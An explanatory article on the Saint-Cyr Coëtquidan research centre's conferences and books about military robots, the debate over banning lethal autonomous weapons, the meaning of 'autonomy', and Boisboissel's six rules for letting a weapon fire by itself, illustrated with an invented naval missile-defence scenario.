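# The Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan research centre and its work on the ethics of military robots

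## The research centre and how its conferences become publications

The Centre de recherche de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (CReC Saint-Cyr, or CREC in older writing) is the research centre of the academy in Brittany where the French Army trains its officers. Since 2010 its staff have brought officers, engineers, lawyers and philosophers together in Paris to discuss robots, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in war, and have published many of the papers as books or special issues of defence journals. Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the centre, is the person most closely associated with this work. He and his co-authors write in their own names, and their arguments are not positions of the Army or the French state, although many of them work for the state.

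### An army school with a research centre

The Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan occupies a military camp in the Morbihan and consists of three schools. The École spéciale militaire de Saint-Cyr, the oldest and best known, takes students by competitive examination. The École militaire interarmes takes serving soldiers and non-commissioned officers, and the École militaire des aspirants de Coëtquidan takes university graduates who will serve on contract. The academy's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2023) lists 650 staff, including 150 civilians, and more than 2,000 cadets trained each year. Half of the cadets stay for one to three years, and the rest take shorter courses.

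Most cadets also study for a degree, either in engineering or in social and political science, and French institutions of higher education have to do research as well as teach, so the academy needs researchers. *L'Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan* (2023), an audit by the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, lists three missions for the centre. It must keep up the quality of the cadets' teaching and satisfy the accrediting bodies; it must provide expertise inside the armed forces ministry; and it must add to the academy's standing through articles, conferences and participation in projects led by arms companies. Work with industry is therefore part of the centre's official job, which matters for the later discussion of independence.

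Sources disagree on when the centre was founded. The national library (BnF) gives 1995 in *Centre de recherche des Écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan*, while the auditors give 1993. The academy celebrated 25 years of research in 2023, which would imply 1998, but that cannot be the founding date because the library also credits the centre with a 1997 volume on partnership between civilians and soldiers. The most plausible date is 1995. The BnF closes the old name in 2021 and refers readers to a successor, the Centre de recherche de l'Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. This looks like only a change of name, since the parent institution had also gone from "Écoles" to "Académie" and the centre was still using the acronym CREC in 2022.

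Stéphane Baudens, the centre's director, described it in the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan's *Le Mag AMSCC* (2023) as the Army's only research centre. He counted 43 permanent teaching researchers on secondment from universities, 14 associates and one research engineer. The centre's four divisions cover ethics and law, European defence and security, changes in conflict, and defence science and technology. The government had already named ethics among the centre's specialities in a reply that the Assemblée nationale published during the 2007–2012 parliament.

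Boisboissel belongs to the ethics and law division, where in 2022 he headed the observatory on what new technologies mean for the armed forces. His colleague Ronan Doaré co-edited the first robot volume and by 2023 was the academy's director general of teaching and research, to whom the centre reports. Didier Danet, another colleague, co-wrote a January 2022 article with Boisboissel on autonomy in lethal weapons. Thierry Berthier, an associate researcher, works on drone swarms and defence against drones.

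### The vocabulary

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS, or SALA in French) selects and attacks targets without human intervention, though the exact definition is disputed. Writers on the subject usually describe the human role in terms of a decision "loop". A person in the loop orders each shot, a person on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it, and a person out of the loop has no part in the decision.

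Real weapons are hard to classify this way. Boisboissel, in the magazine of the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (2025), describes a recent version of the Russian Lancet attack drone that can identify and strike targets with full autonomy, choosing them from categories fixed beforehand. By his account, somebody chose the target categories and launched the drone, but nobody orders the individual strike. Whether the human is "out of the loop" depends on which of these decisions one counts.

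In official French usage, a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS, in French SALIA) is a lethal weapon that has automated decision functions but stays under human control. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry on questions such as autonomous weapons and augmented soldiers, clarified the term in April 2021. Under its definition, the command agrees to let the machine do some of the calculations behind a decision, within a general framework that humans set. The centre used this definition as a starting point for its 2023 conference on AI and command.

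### From a theme to a classroom

The pattern goes back to two meetings that the centre held at the École militaire in Paris on 18 June and 14 December 2010. *Les robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011), published by the commercial press Économica, collects the papers in a 214-page volume with a selection of documents at the back. Its subtitle refers to ethical and legal aspects. The centre had worked on the law of war well before it worked on robots, and the BnF lists a volume on international humanitarian law and the armed forces from 2001. In the 2010s, the centre also turned conferences on irregular war, cyberspace and women in the military into books.

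Conference themes come from what the Army is buying or worrying about. In its activity report, CREC (2022) attributed the ethics division's programme to the growing attention of the media and the courts to military action, the Army's deployments on French soil, and new technologies, including drones, AI and "robots-tueurs" (killer robots). The 2023 conference started from a concept paper on AI that the Army staff wrote in February 2020. The centre then looks for a partner, which varies with the subject. The best documented meetings are listed below; a dash means that no proceedings are mentioned in the centre's programmes or activity report.

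| Date | Theme | Partners | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June and 14 December 2010 | Robots on the battlefield, ethics and law | – | Book, Économica, 2011 |
| 30 January 2019 | AI in the service of defence | Nexter | – |
| 3 December 2020 | AI and mass data from the battlefield | Nexter | – |
| 29 September 2021 | Managing soldiers' sleep | IRBA, the military biomedical institute | *Revue Défense Nationale*, June 2022 |
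| 12 October 2021 | New technologies and combat performance | Procurement and defence innovation agencies | Magazine *DSI*, special issue, December 2021 |
| 9 November 2021 | Autonomy in lethal weapon systems | French Red Cross | Book, Pedone, planned for September 2022 |
| 24 November 2021 | Behavioural engineering in AI | Nexter, Naval Group | – |
| 28 September 2022 | Managing stress | IRBA | *Revue Défense Nationale*, planned for 2023 |
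| 28 September 2023 | AI and military command | Nexter, Naval Group | – |
| 14 November 2024 | AI and simulation | KNDS France, Naval Group | – |

Conferences do not lead to publications as automatically as the 2010 precedent suggests. Boisboissel organised five meetings in the period covered by the 2022 activity report. CREC named a publisher or journal for the proceedings of four of them, but not for the AI day with Nexter. The AI days seem to serve more to let the people who will order, build and use a system hear one another than to produce a book.

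One example is the 2023 meeting, whose printed programme, CReC Saint-Cyr's *Intelligence Artificielle et commandement militaire* (2023), begins with delegation. A commander cannot steer every robot in a swarm by remote control, so he will leave the individual machines to a collective program and keep control of the whole. The programme then covers saturating attacks, in which more threats arrive at once than people can deal with in time, and a unit's survival may depend on a few thousandths of a second. Boisboissel wrote his rules on autonomous fire for this case. The remaining questions concern the chain of command. If machines pass information directly to other machines, the intermediate levels of command may lose their function, and officers may become specialised operators of equipment that makes the decisions. The speakers worked through these problems in the order of a military mission,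 from preparation to conduct to analysis afterwards.

The 2024 meeting was more technical. According to CReC Saint-Cyr's programme, it covered using AI to make simulated enemies react intelligently, and using simulation to produce training data for AI and to test its behaviour before certification. Berthier spoke on using AI to check doctrine for drone swarms before anyone tries it in the field. The legal topics mostly concerned data: the use of military data, sovereignty over it, and the biases that a simulator might pass on to trainees. General Bruno Baratz, head of the Army's future combat command, opened the day, and officers from the staff colleges chaired several sessions.

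The centre can pass its work on to cadets through teaching, but its influence on them is harder to measure than its published output. Its researchers make up half of the academy's resident civilian teachers, according to the Cour des comptes, and they supervise the cadets' own research projects. Baudens lists the augmented soldier and weapon autonomy among the subjects whose real issues cadets should know. On 21 and 22 June 2022, the centre and cadets of the École militaire interarmes tested swarms of observation and combat drones in a platoon with robots, and Boisboissel wrote up the lessons.

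He also taught through a magazine article in March 2025, which he still signed as a research engineer at the centre. The article surveys robots in the war in Ukraine and is mostly about tactics and equipment. Midway through, he calls the practice of hunting individual men with small explosive drones "peu éthique" (hardly ethical), then moves on to improvised bombs. A cadet would learn that the practice raises a moral problem, but not why it does or what rule would forbid it.

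### What the companies contribute

Nexter, now KNDS France, makes armoured vehicles and artillery, and Naval Group builds warships and submarines. Both pay for the centre's chair in artificial intelligence through corporate patronage. The Fondation Saint-Cyr, which raises money for research at the academy, hosts this chair and others that Safran and Thales have financed. Nexter has supported the AI programme since its launch in 2019. Its AI expert Bruno Ricaud also planned the 2023 conference with Boisboissel, and the next one, under the KNDS name, with Boisboissel and Stéphane Cardon, the holder of the AI chair.

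The companies also supply speakers. In 2023, Laurence Kujawa, an ergonomics specialist at Nexter, spoke on why and how to keep a human in the decision loop. Managers from Nexter and Naval Group sat on the closing panel about how the demands of command should shape the design of weapons. During the lunch break, firms showed their products on stands, including a Nexter decision-support system. Outside the conferences, Boisboissel has written a study with GICAT, the trade association of the French land-armaments industry.

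Nothing in the record shows a company altering a text or blocking a speaker. The sums are also modest. The Cour des comptes put the foundation's contribution at about €300,000 a year on average between 2015 and 2022, or some €7,000 for each permanent researcher. These researchers are public servants whose university careers do not depend on Nexter. An earlier audit found irregular management of public money through the foundation and led to a judgment against the people responsible, but it concerned the accounts, not the content of research.

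Any influence more likely works through the choice of questions. Almost every question in the 2023 programme begins with "how": how a commander can trust such systems, how to delegate, how to present information to him so that he still understands it. None is about whether an army should have such weapons at all. The manufacturer that helped draw up the programme has an obvious interest in that framing, but so does the Army, which already assumes in its own AI concept that the systems will come and that command must adapt. The programme does not show which of the two chose the framing.

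The centre partnered with the French Red Cross for its November 2021 meeting on lethal autonomy and chose a legal publisher for the proceedings, which is some evidence against the simple view that industry has captured it. The AI days are good evidence of how French officers and engineers understand the problem of control, but weaker evidence that human control of autonomous weapons is feasible, because some of the people who explained how to achieve it also sell the systems.

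The auditors called the centre's activity stable but limited, with nearly 40 books or contributions to books, about 130 articles and some fifteen events in 2019. They also found few links between the centre and the bodies that develop military thought for the Army, such as its doctrine centre. If they were right, the centre was closer to the arms industry than to the people who write doctrine.

### The augmented soldier

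The cycle is easiest to follow in the programme on the augmented soldier, a soldier whose physical or mental performance is raised by equipment, drugs or other techniques. Safran, which makes aircraft engines and military optics, financed a chair on the subject from 2017 to 2022. A first collective volume appeared in 2017. In the autumn of 2021 Boisboissel held two conferences within a fortnight, and the way they were published shows how the centre chooses an outlet to suit the audience.

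The conference of 29 September dealt with sleep and was held in partnership with IRBA at the Val-de-Grâce, the old military hospital in Paris. Nine months later its papers came out as a supplement to the *Revue Défense Nationale* that Boisboissel edited with Mounir Chennaoui, a professor at IRBA. The conference of 12 October, with the ministry's procurement and innovation agencies, dealt with equipment. Its papers had appeared in the defence magazine *DSI* by the turn of the year, together with an article by Boisboissel on head-mounted equipment that combines several sensors and extends a soldier's vision. A year after the sleep conference, Boisboissel returned to the Val-de-Grâce for a day on stress, again with IRBA.

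He also wrote for wider audiences than the proceedings reached. In 2022, he and a physician, Dr Le Masson, published "The Enhanced Soldier" in the US Army's *Military Review*. The article, the second part of a series, sets out definitions. A French account of the subject for general readers appeared in the September and December issues that year of *Engagement*, the magazine of an association that supports the French Army.

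The range of topics implies a broad idea of augmentation, which includes planned sleep, stress management and better helmets. This breadth is practical because an exhausted soldier gains more from a night's rest than from most devices, and a commander wants to compare all the means he has. But it makes ethical rules harder to set, since a rule that suits a sleep schedule would be far too loose for a stimulant or an implant. A sleep schedule leaves nothing to reverse and carries little risk to health, so the soldier's consent is hardly a separate problem. Consent becomes a problem with stimulants and implants because a subordinate may not feel free to refuse what a superior recommends, and the effects may outlast his service.

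The centre lists the ethical and legal issues of the augmented soldier as a separate research programme. The ethics division's publications include work by Renaud Bouvet, who wrote a chapter on health law and the difference between the repaired and the augmented human being. The 2021 and 2022 conferences, however, covered less contentious subjects: rest, stress and equipment that a soldier can take off.

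## The collective volumes on military robots and the question of a ban

The centre's researchers edited five collective volumes on military robots between 2011 and 2018, and the proceedings of the conference with the French Red Cross followed in 2022. The first three volumes cover robotisation in general. In 2015 the editors asked on the cover of that year's volume whether states should ban drones and "killer robots". Of the contributors who took a clear side on autonomous weapons, one supported a ban and two opposed it. The case against a ban depends heavily on what "autonomous" means, and the 2018 volume is largely about that word.

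### The first three volumes

The 2011 volume that Doaré and Hude edited already contained a position that recurs in the later books. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher and physicist at the University of Namur and an associate researcher at the centre, wrote a short chapter on autonomous robots and the "irreducible and complementary" place of the officer's ethics. The phrase seems to mean that engineers may build rules into a machine, but the officer's moral judgement has to work alongside those rules and no program can replace it.

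The second volume, *La guerre robotisée* (Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel, 2012), is more concerned with command. It starts from the observation that robots had reached the battlefield without being properly integrated into the chain of command or strategy. In a separate study, Tisseron (2012), another associate researcher, argued that robotisation had only just begun, with the United States and Israel in the lead. He wrote that armies wanted robots to keep soldiers out of danger and to save money. A remote-controlled machine does both, so neither motive requires a weapon that chooses its own targets.

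The third book brought this work to American readers. The Combat Studies Institute, a publisher within the US Army's Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, released it in January 2014 as a joint project with Saint-Cyr. Gott (2014) announced the book for the US Army in *Robots on the Battlefield* and recommended it to commanders, planners and national policy makers, saying its conclusions would challenge common assumptions about war in the near future. The French side probably wanted English-speaking readers. The lawyer Philippe Ryfman later observed in *In times of remote-control war*, a review for the journal *Alternatives Humanitaires*, that most publications on military robots are in English.

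*Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet et al., 2014) is more an anthology than a new piece of research. According to the French defence ministry's library, it includes chapters from *La guerre robotisée* and from *The Use of Robots on the Battlefield*, a Czech collection edited by Vaclav Krivanek and Alexandr Stefek. Lambert's chapter, *The Irreducible and Complementary Place of Officer's Ethics*, is translated from the first French volume, published in 2011. American officers were therefore reading, at least in part, what French authors had written before states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

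In 260 pages, Doaré and colleagues cover the digitisation of the battlefield, future wars, the organisation of units, the law on military robots, civil liberties and ethics. The material on units continues the 2012 complaint that command had not caught up with the equipment. Civil liberties are a less obvious subject for an army publisher, but they are relevant because robots that monitor a battlefield can also monitor a demonstration. The editors covered police robots at length in their next book.

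### Why the drone is a separate case

*Drones et killer robots* (Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel, 2015) names two kinds of machine in its title, and several contributors carefully distinguished between them. Danet explained the book's plan in Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »*, an overview of the chapters. The drones that armies used at the time were remote-controlled aircraft, and a person decided whether they fired. Océane Zubeldia traced such machines back to the Second World War and to the unmanned aircraft of the 1960s. De Boisboissel described how robots can multiply soldiers' capabilities or replace soldiers in dangerous or dull work and in contaminated areas.

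Critics commonly objected to drones on moral grounds because the United States used them to kill chosen individuals in countries such as Yemen. Stéphane Taillat answered that the drone is a tool that serves a tactic, and the tactic serves a strategy. Danet concluded from this that critics should attack the policy of targeted killing, because a ban on armed drones would leave the policy in place and only change how a government carries it out.

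This is only partly convincing. A government that wants to kill someone abroad can send a manned aircraft or a commando unit, but it then risks its own people. A tool that removes that risk makes the policy easier to choose. Danet rejected the idea that violence between states rises with technical progress. That idea is surely false as a general law, but a critic of drones needs only the narrower claim that drones made this particular policy easier to choose.

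The distinction between autopilots and autonomous weapons is sound, however. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who also wrote for the 2015 volume, explained in *Terminator Ethics* (2014) that an aircraft on autopilot still has a human present, whereas an autonomous weapon is meant to operate with no human in the loop. He warned that lawyers who tried to cover both machines with one argument would run into serious trouble in court.

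### Whether the law has a gap

Before discussing a ban, the contributors argued that robots are already subject to law. Thierry Daups examined the overall legal framework, Ronan Doaré covered liability and public law, and Caroline Brandao, a lawyer associated with the Red Cross movement, covered international humanitarian law. Brandao held that new weapons must comply with existing law, but accepted that some problems might call for additional rules. Dominik Gerhold and Marion Vironda-Dubray, lawyers from the defence ministry, analysed what the law requires of soldiers who use robots.

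Danet illustrated the point with the car. The articles of the French Civil Code on liability are older than the automobile, yet judges applied them to road accidents without difficulty. The example only partly supports his point, because France passed a special law on compensation for traffic accidents in 1985, when the general rules were serving many victims badly. A legislature may still decide that a new kind of machine needs its own rules, even after courts have applied existing law to it for decades.

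Ryfman thought Brandao's view too optimistic and attributed it to her institutional position, which might explain the view but does not refute it. A better objection is that the chapters on existing law mainly support the claim that the law applies, rather than the claim that it is enough. Alexandre Mayol and Julie David partly addressed whether it is enough by proposing that manufacturers make their robots traceable, that owners register them, and that everyone involved build in accident prevention from the design stage. They opposed giving robots legal personality.

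### The argument for a ban

Jean-Marie Fardeau, then the director of Human Rights Watch in France, made the case for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. He gave four reasons: such weapons cannot respect humanitarian law, they lack human emotions, they make war easier to start, and they leave nobody responsible for the damage. The international coalition to which his organisation belongs developed the same reasons three years later in a report on France, Campagne contre les robots tueurs' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

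1. Once someone activates it, a fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without human control.
2. The law obliges an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and to take precautions. These duties require an understanding of context that no machine has or will have in the foreseeable future.
3. A machine has no compassion and no inhibition about killing, and it cannot assess whether an order is moral.
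4. A state that risks fewer of its own soldiers goes to war more readily.
5. When such a weapon kills unlawfully, nobody fully answers for it. The machine cannot intend a crime, and neither the programmer nor the commander can foresee everything it will do.
6. Existing law governs how armies use weapons but does not stop anyone from developing or producing them, so a new treaty is necessary.

Conclusion: states should ban these weapons before anyone deploys them.

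Premises 2 to 5 are separate reasons, so refuting one does not refute the argument, but they are not equally strong. The second depends on what machines cannot do, and machine perception and reasoning have improved a great deal since 2018. It also has little force against a weapon that only shoots at incoming missiles over the open sea, where there are few civilians to recognise. The third can also support opponents of a ban, because soldiers also kill out of fear and revenge. The fourth also applies to remote-controlled drones, so it gives no special reason to ban autonomy.

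The fifth premise is harder to dismiss. Blaming a commander for deploying a weapon he cannot predict answers it only if the law treats that decision as a wrong in itself. In his conclusion to the book, Danet named the weakening of political and operational responsibility as the central danger of military AI.

The campaign also argues that it is wrong to let an algorithm decide whether a person lives or dies, even if the machine never makes mistakes. It ties this argument to the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" apply where no treaty does. It cites opinion polls, open letters from scientists and statements by religious leaders as evidence of public conscience, and these show widespread opposition. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, which may be one more reason why the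 campaign wants a treaty.

### The argument against, and the campaign's reply

Two contributors answered Fardeau. Éric Pomès argued that existing rules are enough to prevent and punish abuses committed with autonomous robots. Danet, who in his chapter called the proposal a "road to hell paved with good intentions", argued that a ban would achieve little because nobody can say precisely what it forbids.

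Danet first argued that a rule is useless if everyone can foresee that it will not influence behaviour. He then argued that a ban on autonomous weapons has to define autonomy, which in the proper sense is the human capacity to act on laws one has given oneself. No machine has this capacity, so he concluded that the killer robot does not exist and that legislators should not make laws for science fiction. He put the risk of a military robot freeing itself from its operators at nil.

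The two positions are less compatible than their common conclusion suggests. Danet conceded that if machines became autonomous in this strong sense, armies could not use them without thoroughly renewing the legal and ethical framework, whereas Pomès relied on the existing framework to deal with autonomous robots. Both can be right only if Pomès had a weaker kind of autonomy in mind. In that case, however, the killer robot is no longer science fiction, and Danet's main objection no longer applies.

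This is the central weakness of Danet's chapter, because the campaign's definition, taken from the International Committee of the Red Cross, does not mention self-given laws. A missile with a list of target types could meet this definition without any will of its own. Ryfman found Danet's demonstration rigorous but "somewhat peremptory", since it assumes that existing systems will not evolve. The Lancet drone that Boisboissel described in 2025, which picks its targets from categories fixed in advance, suggests that Ryfman was right.

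The campaign answered the objections of this kind one by one, though it was addressing reluctant governments and not the book.

It replied to the charge that a ban is premature by noting that opponents of the landmine treaty had said the same. States had banned blinding lasers, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), before anyone used them on a battlefield. On the missing definition, it argued that states settle definitions during negotiations, as they did for cluster munitions and chemical weapons. On existing law, it pointed out that few states carry out the legal review of new weapons that the Geneva rules require, and that those that do each follow their own procedure. It also maintained that a treaty affects countries that have not joined it. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had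 not signed the convention against them.

These replies are convincing on whether a ban is premature, since a preventive ban is meant to come before the weapon exists. They are less convincing on whether a ban would work. A blinding laser can be recognised by what it does to the eye, but autonomy is mostly a matter of software, and inspectors cannot see the setting that determines whether a vehicle needs a person's order to fire. The campaign credits the landmine treaty with cutting the number of victims by 90% in fifteen years, but mine clearance and the end of several wars must account for part of that fall.

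The definition is hard to apply to Phalanx, an American gun system that defends ships against missiles. By the campaign's own account, it can detect, track and engage threats automatically while a human supervises. Under a strict reading of "select and attack without human intervention", the ban might cover it, and navies would then refuse to sign. If supervision exempts it, much depends on what a supervisor can do in a few seconds. The campaign was right to ask states to specify the human control they require for identifying, selecting and attacking targets, but most of the disagreement is over what that control should be.

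The 2015 volume gave opponents of a ban more space than its supporters. Danet wrote the conclusion, a chapter against the ban and the published overview, in which he called the fear of a legal vacuum "inepte" (inane). Ryfman welcomed the book as one of the first major works on the subject in French, but said that it had gone relatively unnoticed and that the balance of expertise sometimes favoured the military. He also criticised the campaign, which in his view had trouble keeping the public mobilised and had apparently not slowed the development of the weapons at all.

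### What "autonomous" means

By 2018 the centre saw the subject as more urgent. In 2015 Danet had written that remote-controlled machines would raise only practical questions for some time and that there was no hurry to decide. The centre's next volume, *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), was a special issue of the *Revue Défense Nationale*. Its summary describes autonomy as central to the next fifteen years for manufacturers, military staffs and diplomats. In it, Bezombes wrote about vocabulary and joint doctrine, and Seydoux about the spread of civilian drone technology.

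In *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie* (2018), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université, draws a distinction that the 2015 argument had lacked, between philosophical and technical autonomy. In the philosophical sense, an autonomous being sets its own goals. A car with this kind of autonomy might refuse to take its owner to the swimming pool because the parking there is inconvenient. In the technical sense, a chain of physical causes leads from the sensors to the action without a human in between. A car with this kind of autonomy works out its own route to the pool its owner has chosen.

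Ganascia then applied the distinction to the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "selects" its target. If selecting means sorting sensor data by a criterion someone fixed in advance, such as the radar signature of a tank, nothing is new, because a landmine already fires without human intervention and usually contains no AI. If it means that the weapon decides for itself what counts as a target, that would be a revolution, but nobody knows how to build such a weapon, and no responsible soldier would want one that did not obey orders. He concluded that the fear of a new generation of killer robots had little foundation. Earlier that year he had analysed the calls for a moratorium in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), written with Thomas Powers and Catherine Tessier, who wrote the chapter on defining autonomy in the 2015 book.

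The distinction is useful, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, so an autonomous weapon's resemblance to a mine is not reassuring. A mine also stays where someone put it, whereas an autonomous weapon may move. Predicting what such a weapon will do is also difficult. Ganascia described today's autonomous agents as sequences of perfectly identified causes, yet he began the article by noting that engineers call machines autonomous when their behaviour is both effective and unpredictable. A weapon can be autonomous only in the technical sense, pursue exactly the goal that its commander set, and still hit something he did not expect. This can happen when a system has learned from examples what a tank looks like, because nobody has written down the full criterion it uses.

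Ganascia himself proposed using automation to protect human autonomy. A pilot who blacks out under acceleration cannot act on his own decisions, and an autopilot that holds course and altitude until he wakes helps him keep to them. Ganascia extended this to operators whose attention is overloaded. The extension matters for weapons because operator overload is the usual reason for letting a machine fire. However, an operator cannot take back a shot the way a pilot can correct his course after waking.

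Four years later, *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022), a study for the French think tank Ifri, found that disputes over the word "autonomy" were still holding back the classification and regulation of these weapons. Danet could take this as confirmation of his doubts about a ban. The disputes also complicate regulation short of a ban, because that needs a definition too.

### Following a rule and judging

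Lambert's argument was ethical and began with the difference between following rules and judging morally. *Conscience militaire artificielle et monde militaire*, a paper on the Army's website, quotes him and briefly explains this difference. A machine can classify, store and correlate information, but a moral judgement requires interpretation. Interpretation cannot become an equation without turning into a fixed legal rule, which morality is not. Lambert added that describing machines in human terms is itself an ethical problem, because it invites people to treat an imitation as the real thing.

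Proportionality is an example of what he meant. A commander may lawfully strike a building that shelters civilians if the expected military advantage is great enough. An engineer could give a machine a threshold for such cases, and the machine could apply it without error. But the engineer would then have made the judgement, months earlier and without knowing anything about the building or the people in it.

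A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why it matters, if the machine breaks the law less often than a frightened soldier does. Lambert's argument does not answer that question about results. It shows that someone must remain answerable for the judgement, which is compatible with machines doing part of the work. This explains why Lambert could side, in the 2015 book, with the military engineer Thierry Pichevin and George Lucas, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy. By Danet's account, all three wanted designers to build ethical principles into the machines from the start. Their position was between Fardeau's ban and Pomès's confidence in existing law.

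In *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, Lambert (2022) later considered the harder case of combat with very large numbers of fast machines that exchange data at high frequency and may act in several places at once. Even a good set of built-in rules may fail here, since the rules that each machine follows do not determine what the group will do.

### The volume with the Red Cross

The summary of Centre de recherche des écoles de Coëtquidan's *Les enjeux de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* (2022), the proceedings of the 2021 conference, opens with a promise by the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, that France would not let killer robots emerge. It uses this promise to draw a clear line between killer robots and machines that need some autonomy to cope with unknown surroundings and to relieve soldiers of time-consuming piloting. In 2015 Danet had denied that the killer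 robot existed. The organisers of the 2021 conference took the rejection of killer robots as given and asked why it was so strong and how much autonomy a weapon could have without becoming a killer robot.

Soldiers, lawyers, scientists, humanitarian workers and people from private companies spoke in four sessions. These covered the issues that autonomy raises, French diplomacy, the conclusions of the Defence Ethics Committee, and the case for a stronger ethical and legal framework. The last session reopened the question of whether the framework needed strengthening, which the 2015 volume had treated as nearly settled, although Brandao acknowledged at the time that humanitarian law might need additional rules.

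## Boisboissel's conditions for letting a weapon fire by itself

Boisboissel had already proposed an answer to the 2021 conference's question of how much autonomy a weapon may have. In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers and public figures, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2016 Boisboissel rejected the ban in *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons* and proposed six rules instead. Under these rules an officer may switch a weapon into an "autonomous shooting mode", in which it fires without an order for each shot.

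In May 2015, before the letter appeared, he contributed *Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* to a military technology conference in Brno. The paper covers the benefits of such weapons, the ethical issues and several scenarios for deployment. His reply also started with what an army would gain. A machine reacts faster than a person, can cope with saturation attacks and does not get tired. He thought a ban impractical because anyone can adapt civilian recognition software to military use. He also feared that a ban would hinder work on defences against enemy autonomous weapons, but this argument is weak because a treaty could ban the weapons and still allow research on jamming or intercepting them.

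### The six rules

Slightly reworded, the rules are:

1. Trained military decision-makers activate the autonomous shooting mode.
2. The same people can switch it off at any time. This requires a direct link to the machine, with backups.
3. They limit each activation in time and space.
4. The system tracks and records every activation.
5. They use the mode only against saturating threats that are too fast for human reactions, in hostile environments, or where people have limited access.
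6. No self-learning process takes part in detecting targets, acquiring them or telling them apart.

The essay sets other conditions not in this list: certification before use, automatic shutdown if the link fails, and no use in cities. Like Danet, he saw no gap in the law, because humanitarian law already covers these weapons and a commander who deploys them unlawfully must answer for it in court. The Defence Ethics Committee later took the same view of military AI in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025).

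Boisboissel limited the mode to hostile environments, but this is a loose restriction because most battlefields are hostile. He allowed it in defence and also in high-intensity attacks when a commander can no longer coordinate lethal actions himself and the survival of his troops is at stake. By 2022 he had replaced "hostile environments" with the much narrower category of areas where human presence is totally prohibited, but he also seems to have added air and naval combat as separate cases.

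### A missile attack at sea

Air defence at sea fits Boisboissel's conditions best. According to the American think tank CNAS (2021), the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first prompted the US military to automate parts of its air defence. Speed is still the main reason to automate. In *Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte*, a study of autonomous systems in a naval force, Corman and Lavernhe (2026) argue that autonomy often lets a navy act faster and better.

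Boisboissel mentions the Phalanx gun but does not work through an attack, so the following example applies his rules to one, using invented figures. A frigate sails with a small uncrewed boat that carries a gun and receives orders by radio.

Before the voyage, engineers certify the boat's software. Boisboissel wants them to use formal methods, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The code recognises a missile by fixed criteria such as speed, height and course.

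The captain then configures the gun for the area. It may fire only east of the frigate, within five kilometres, at objects flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres per second. The mode ends after three minutes unless the captain renews it.

Eight missiles appear on a boat's radar 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 80 seconds, but the gun can reach them only for the last 17, so an officer who approved each shot would have about two seconds per missile. The captain instead has roughly a minute to make one decision, whether to let the boat fire by itself. He checks that the attack fits the rules of engagement and that no friendly aircraft is in the sector, then activates the autonomous mode. From then on the boat sets the order of targets and fires.

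When three missiles are left, the enemy jams the radio. If the backup link fails too, the boat leaves autonomous mode by itself and stops firing. The captain then has to use the frigate's own guns, which are controlled by cable, against the remaining missiles.

If the link holds, the captain can switch the mode off once the last missile is down, or earlier if a rescue helicopter enters the sector. Switching it off prevents further shots but cannot recall a shell already in the air. Similarly, nobody can redirect a "fire-and-forget" missile after launch, as Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) note in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French Senate.

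Afterwards, investigators read the black box, which records who activated the mode, when and within what limits, and what the gun fired at. If the gun hit a helicopter inside those limits, they question the captain's choices. If the gun fired outside the limits, they examine the software and its certification.

In this example, a few measurements distinguish a missile close to the sea from almost anything else. The gun does not need to learn what a missile looks like, so the ban on self-learning is only a small disadvantage to the navy.

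### Why he excludes cities

Boisboissel considered air, sea, underwater, desert and underground spaces suitable for autonomous fire. He thought cities too risky, because a machine would have to identify possible targets and interpret their behaviour among many different people and objects. *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire* (2019), which draws on Lambert, gives examples of what can go wrong. A smiling man may have hostile intentions, an enemy who is able to fire may be waiting for an order, and a child may aim a toy gun at a soldier.

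Measuring speed or height cannot distinguish the child from a gunman. Boisboissel added that nobody can specify distrust in a computer language. This is less convincing, because a system can learn from examples what nobody has written down, but his own rules forbid that kind of learning for target recognition. A weapon that relies on fixed, handwritten criteria cannot operate well in a city, so excluding cities follows from the ban on self-learning.

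It should have been in the list. An army that adopted only the six rules could use the mode against a swarm of drones over a town, because a swarm is a saturating threat and a commander could comply with the limit in space by drawing a line around the town.

### Obeying rules without judging

The 2019 article is mostly about whether a machine could have something like a conscience. Boisboissel describes what an infantryman is aware of in battle, from his comrades and the terrain to the meaning of his own acts. He concludes that machines may imitate some of this awareness but will never judge an act morally, partly because, as Lambert argues, such judgement needs interpretation.

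He also thought machines were incapable of intuition. In his example, a French cavalry officer in an African city in 2011 had a crossroads checked a second time because something felt wrong, although the first check had found nothing and his captain was telling him to hurry. The second check found an enemy armoured vehicle. The story shows why soldiers value intuition, but it is weak evidence that intuition is reliable, because officers have no such story to tell when a bad feeling comes to nothing.

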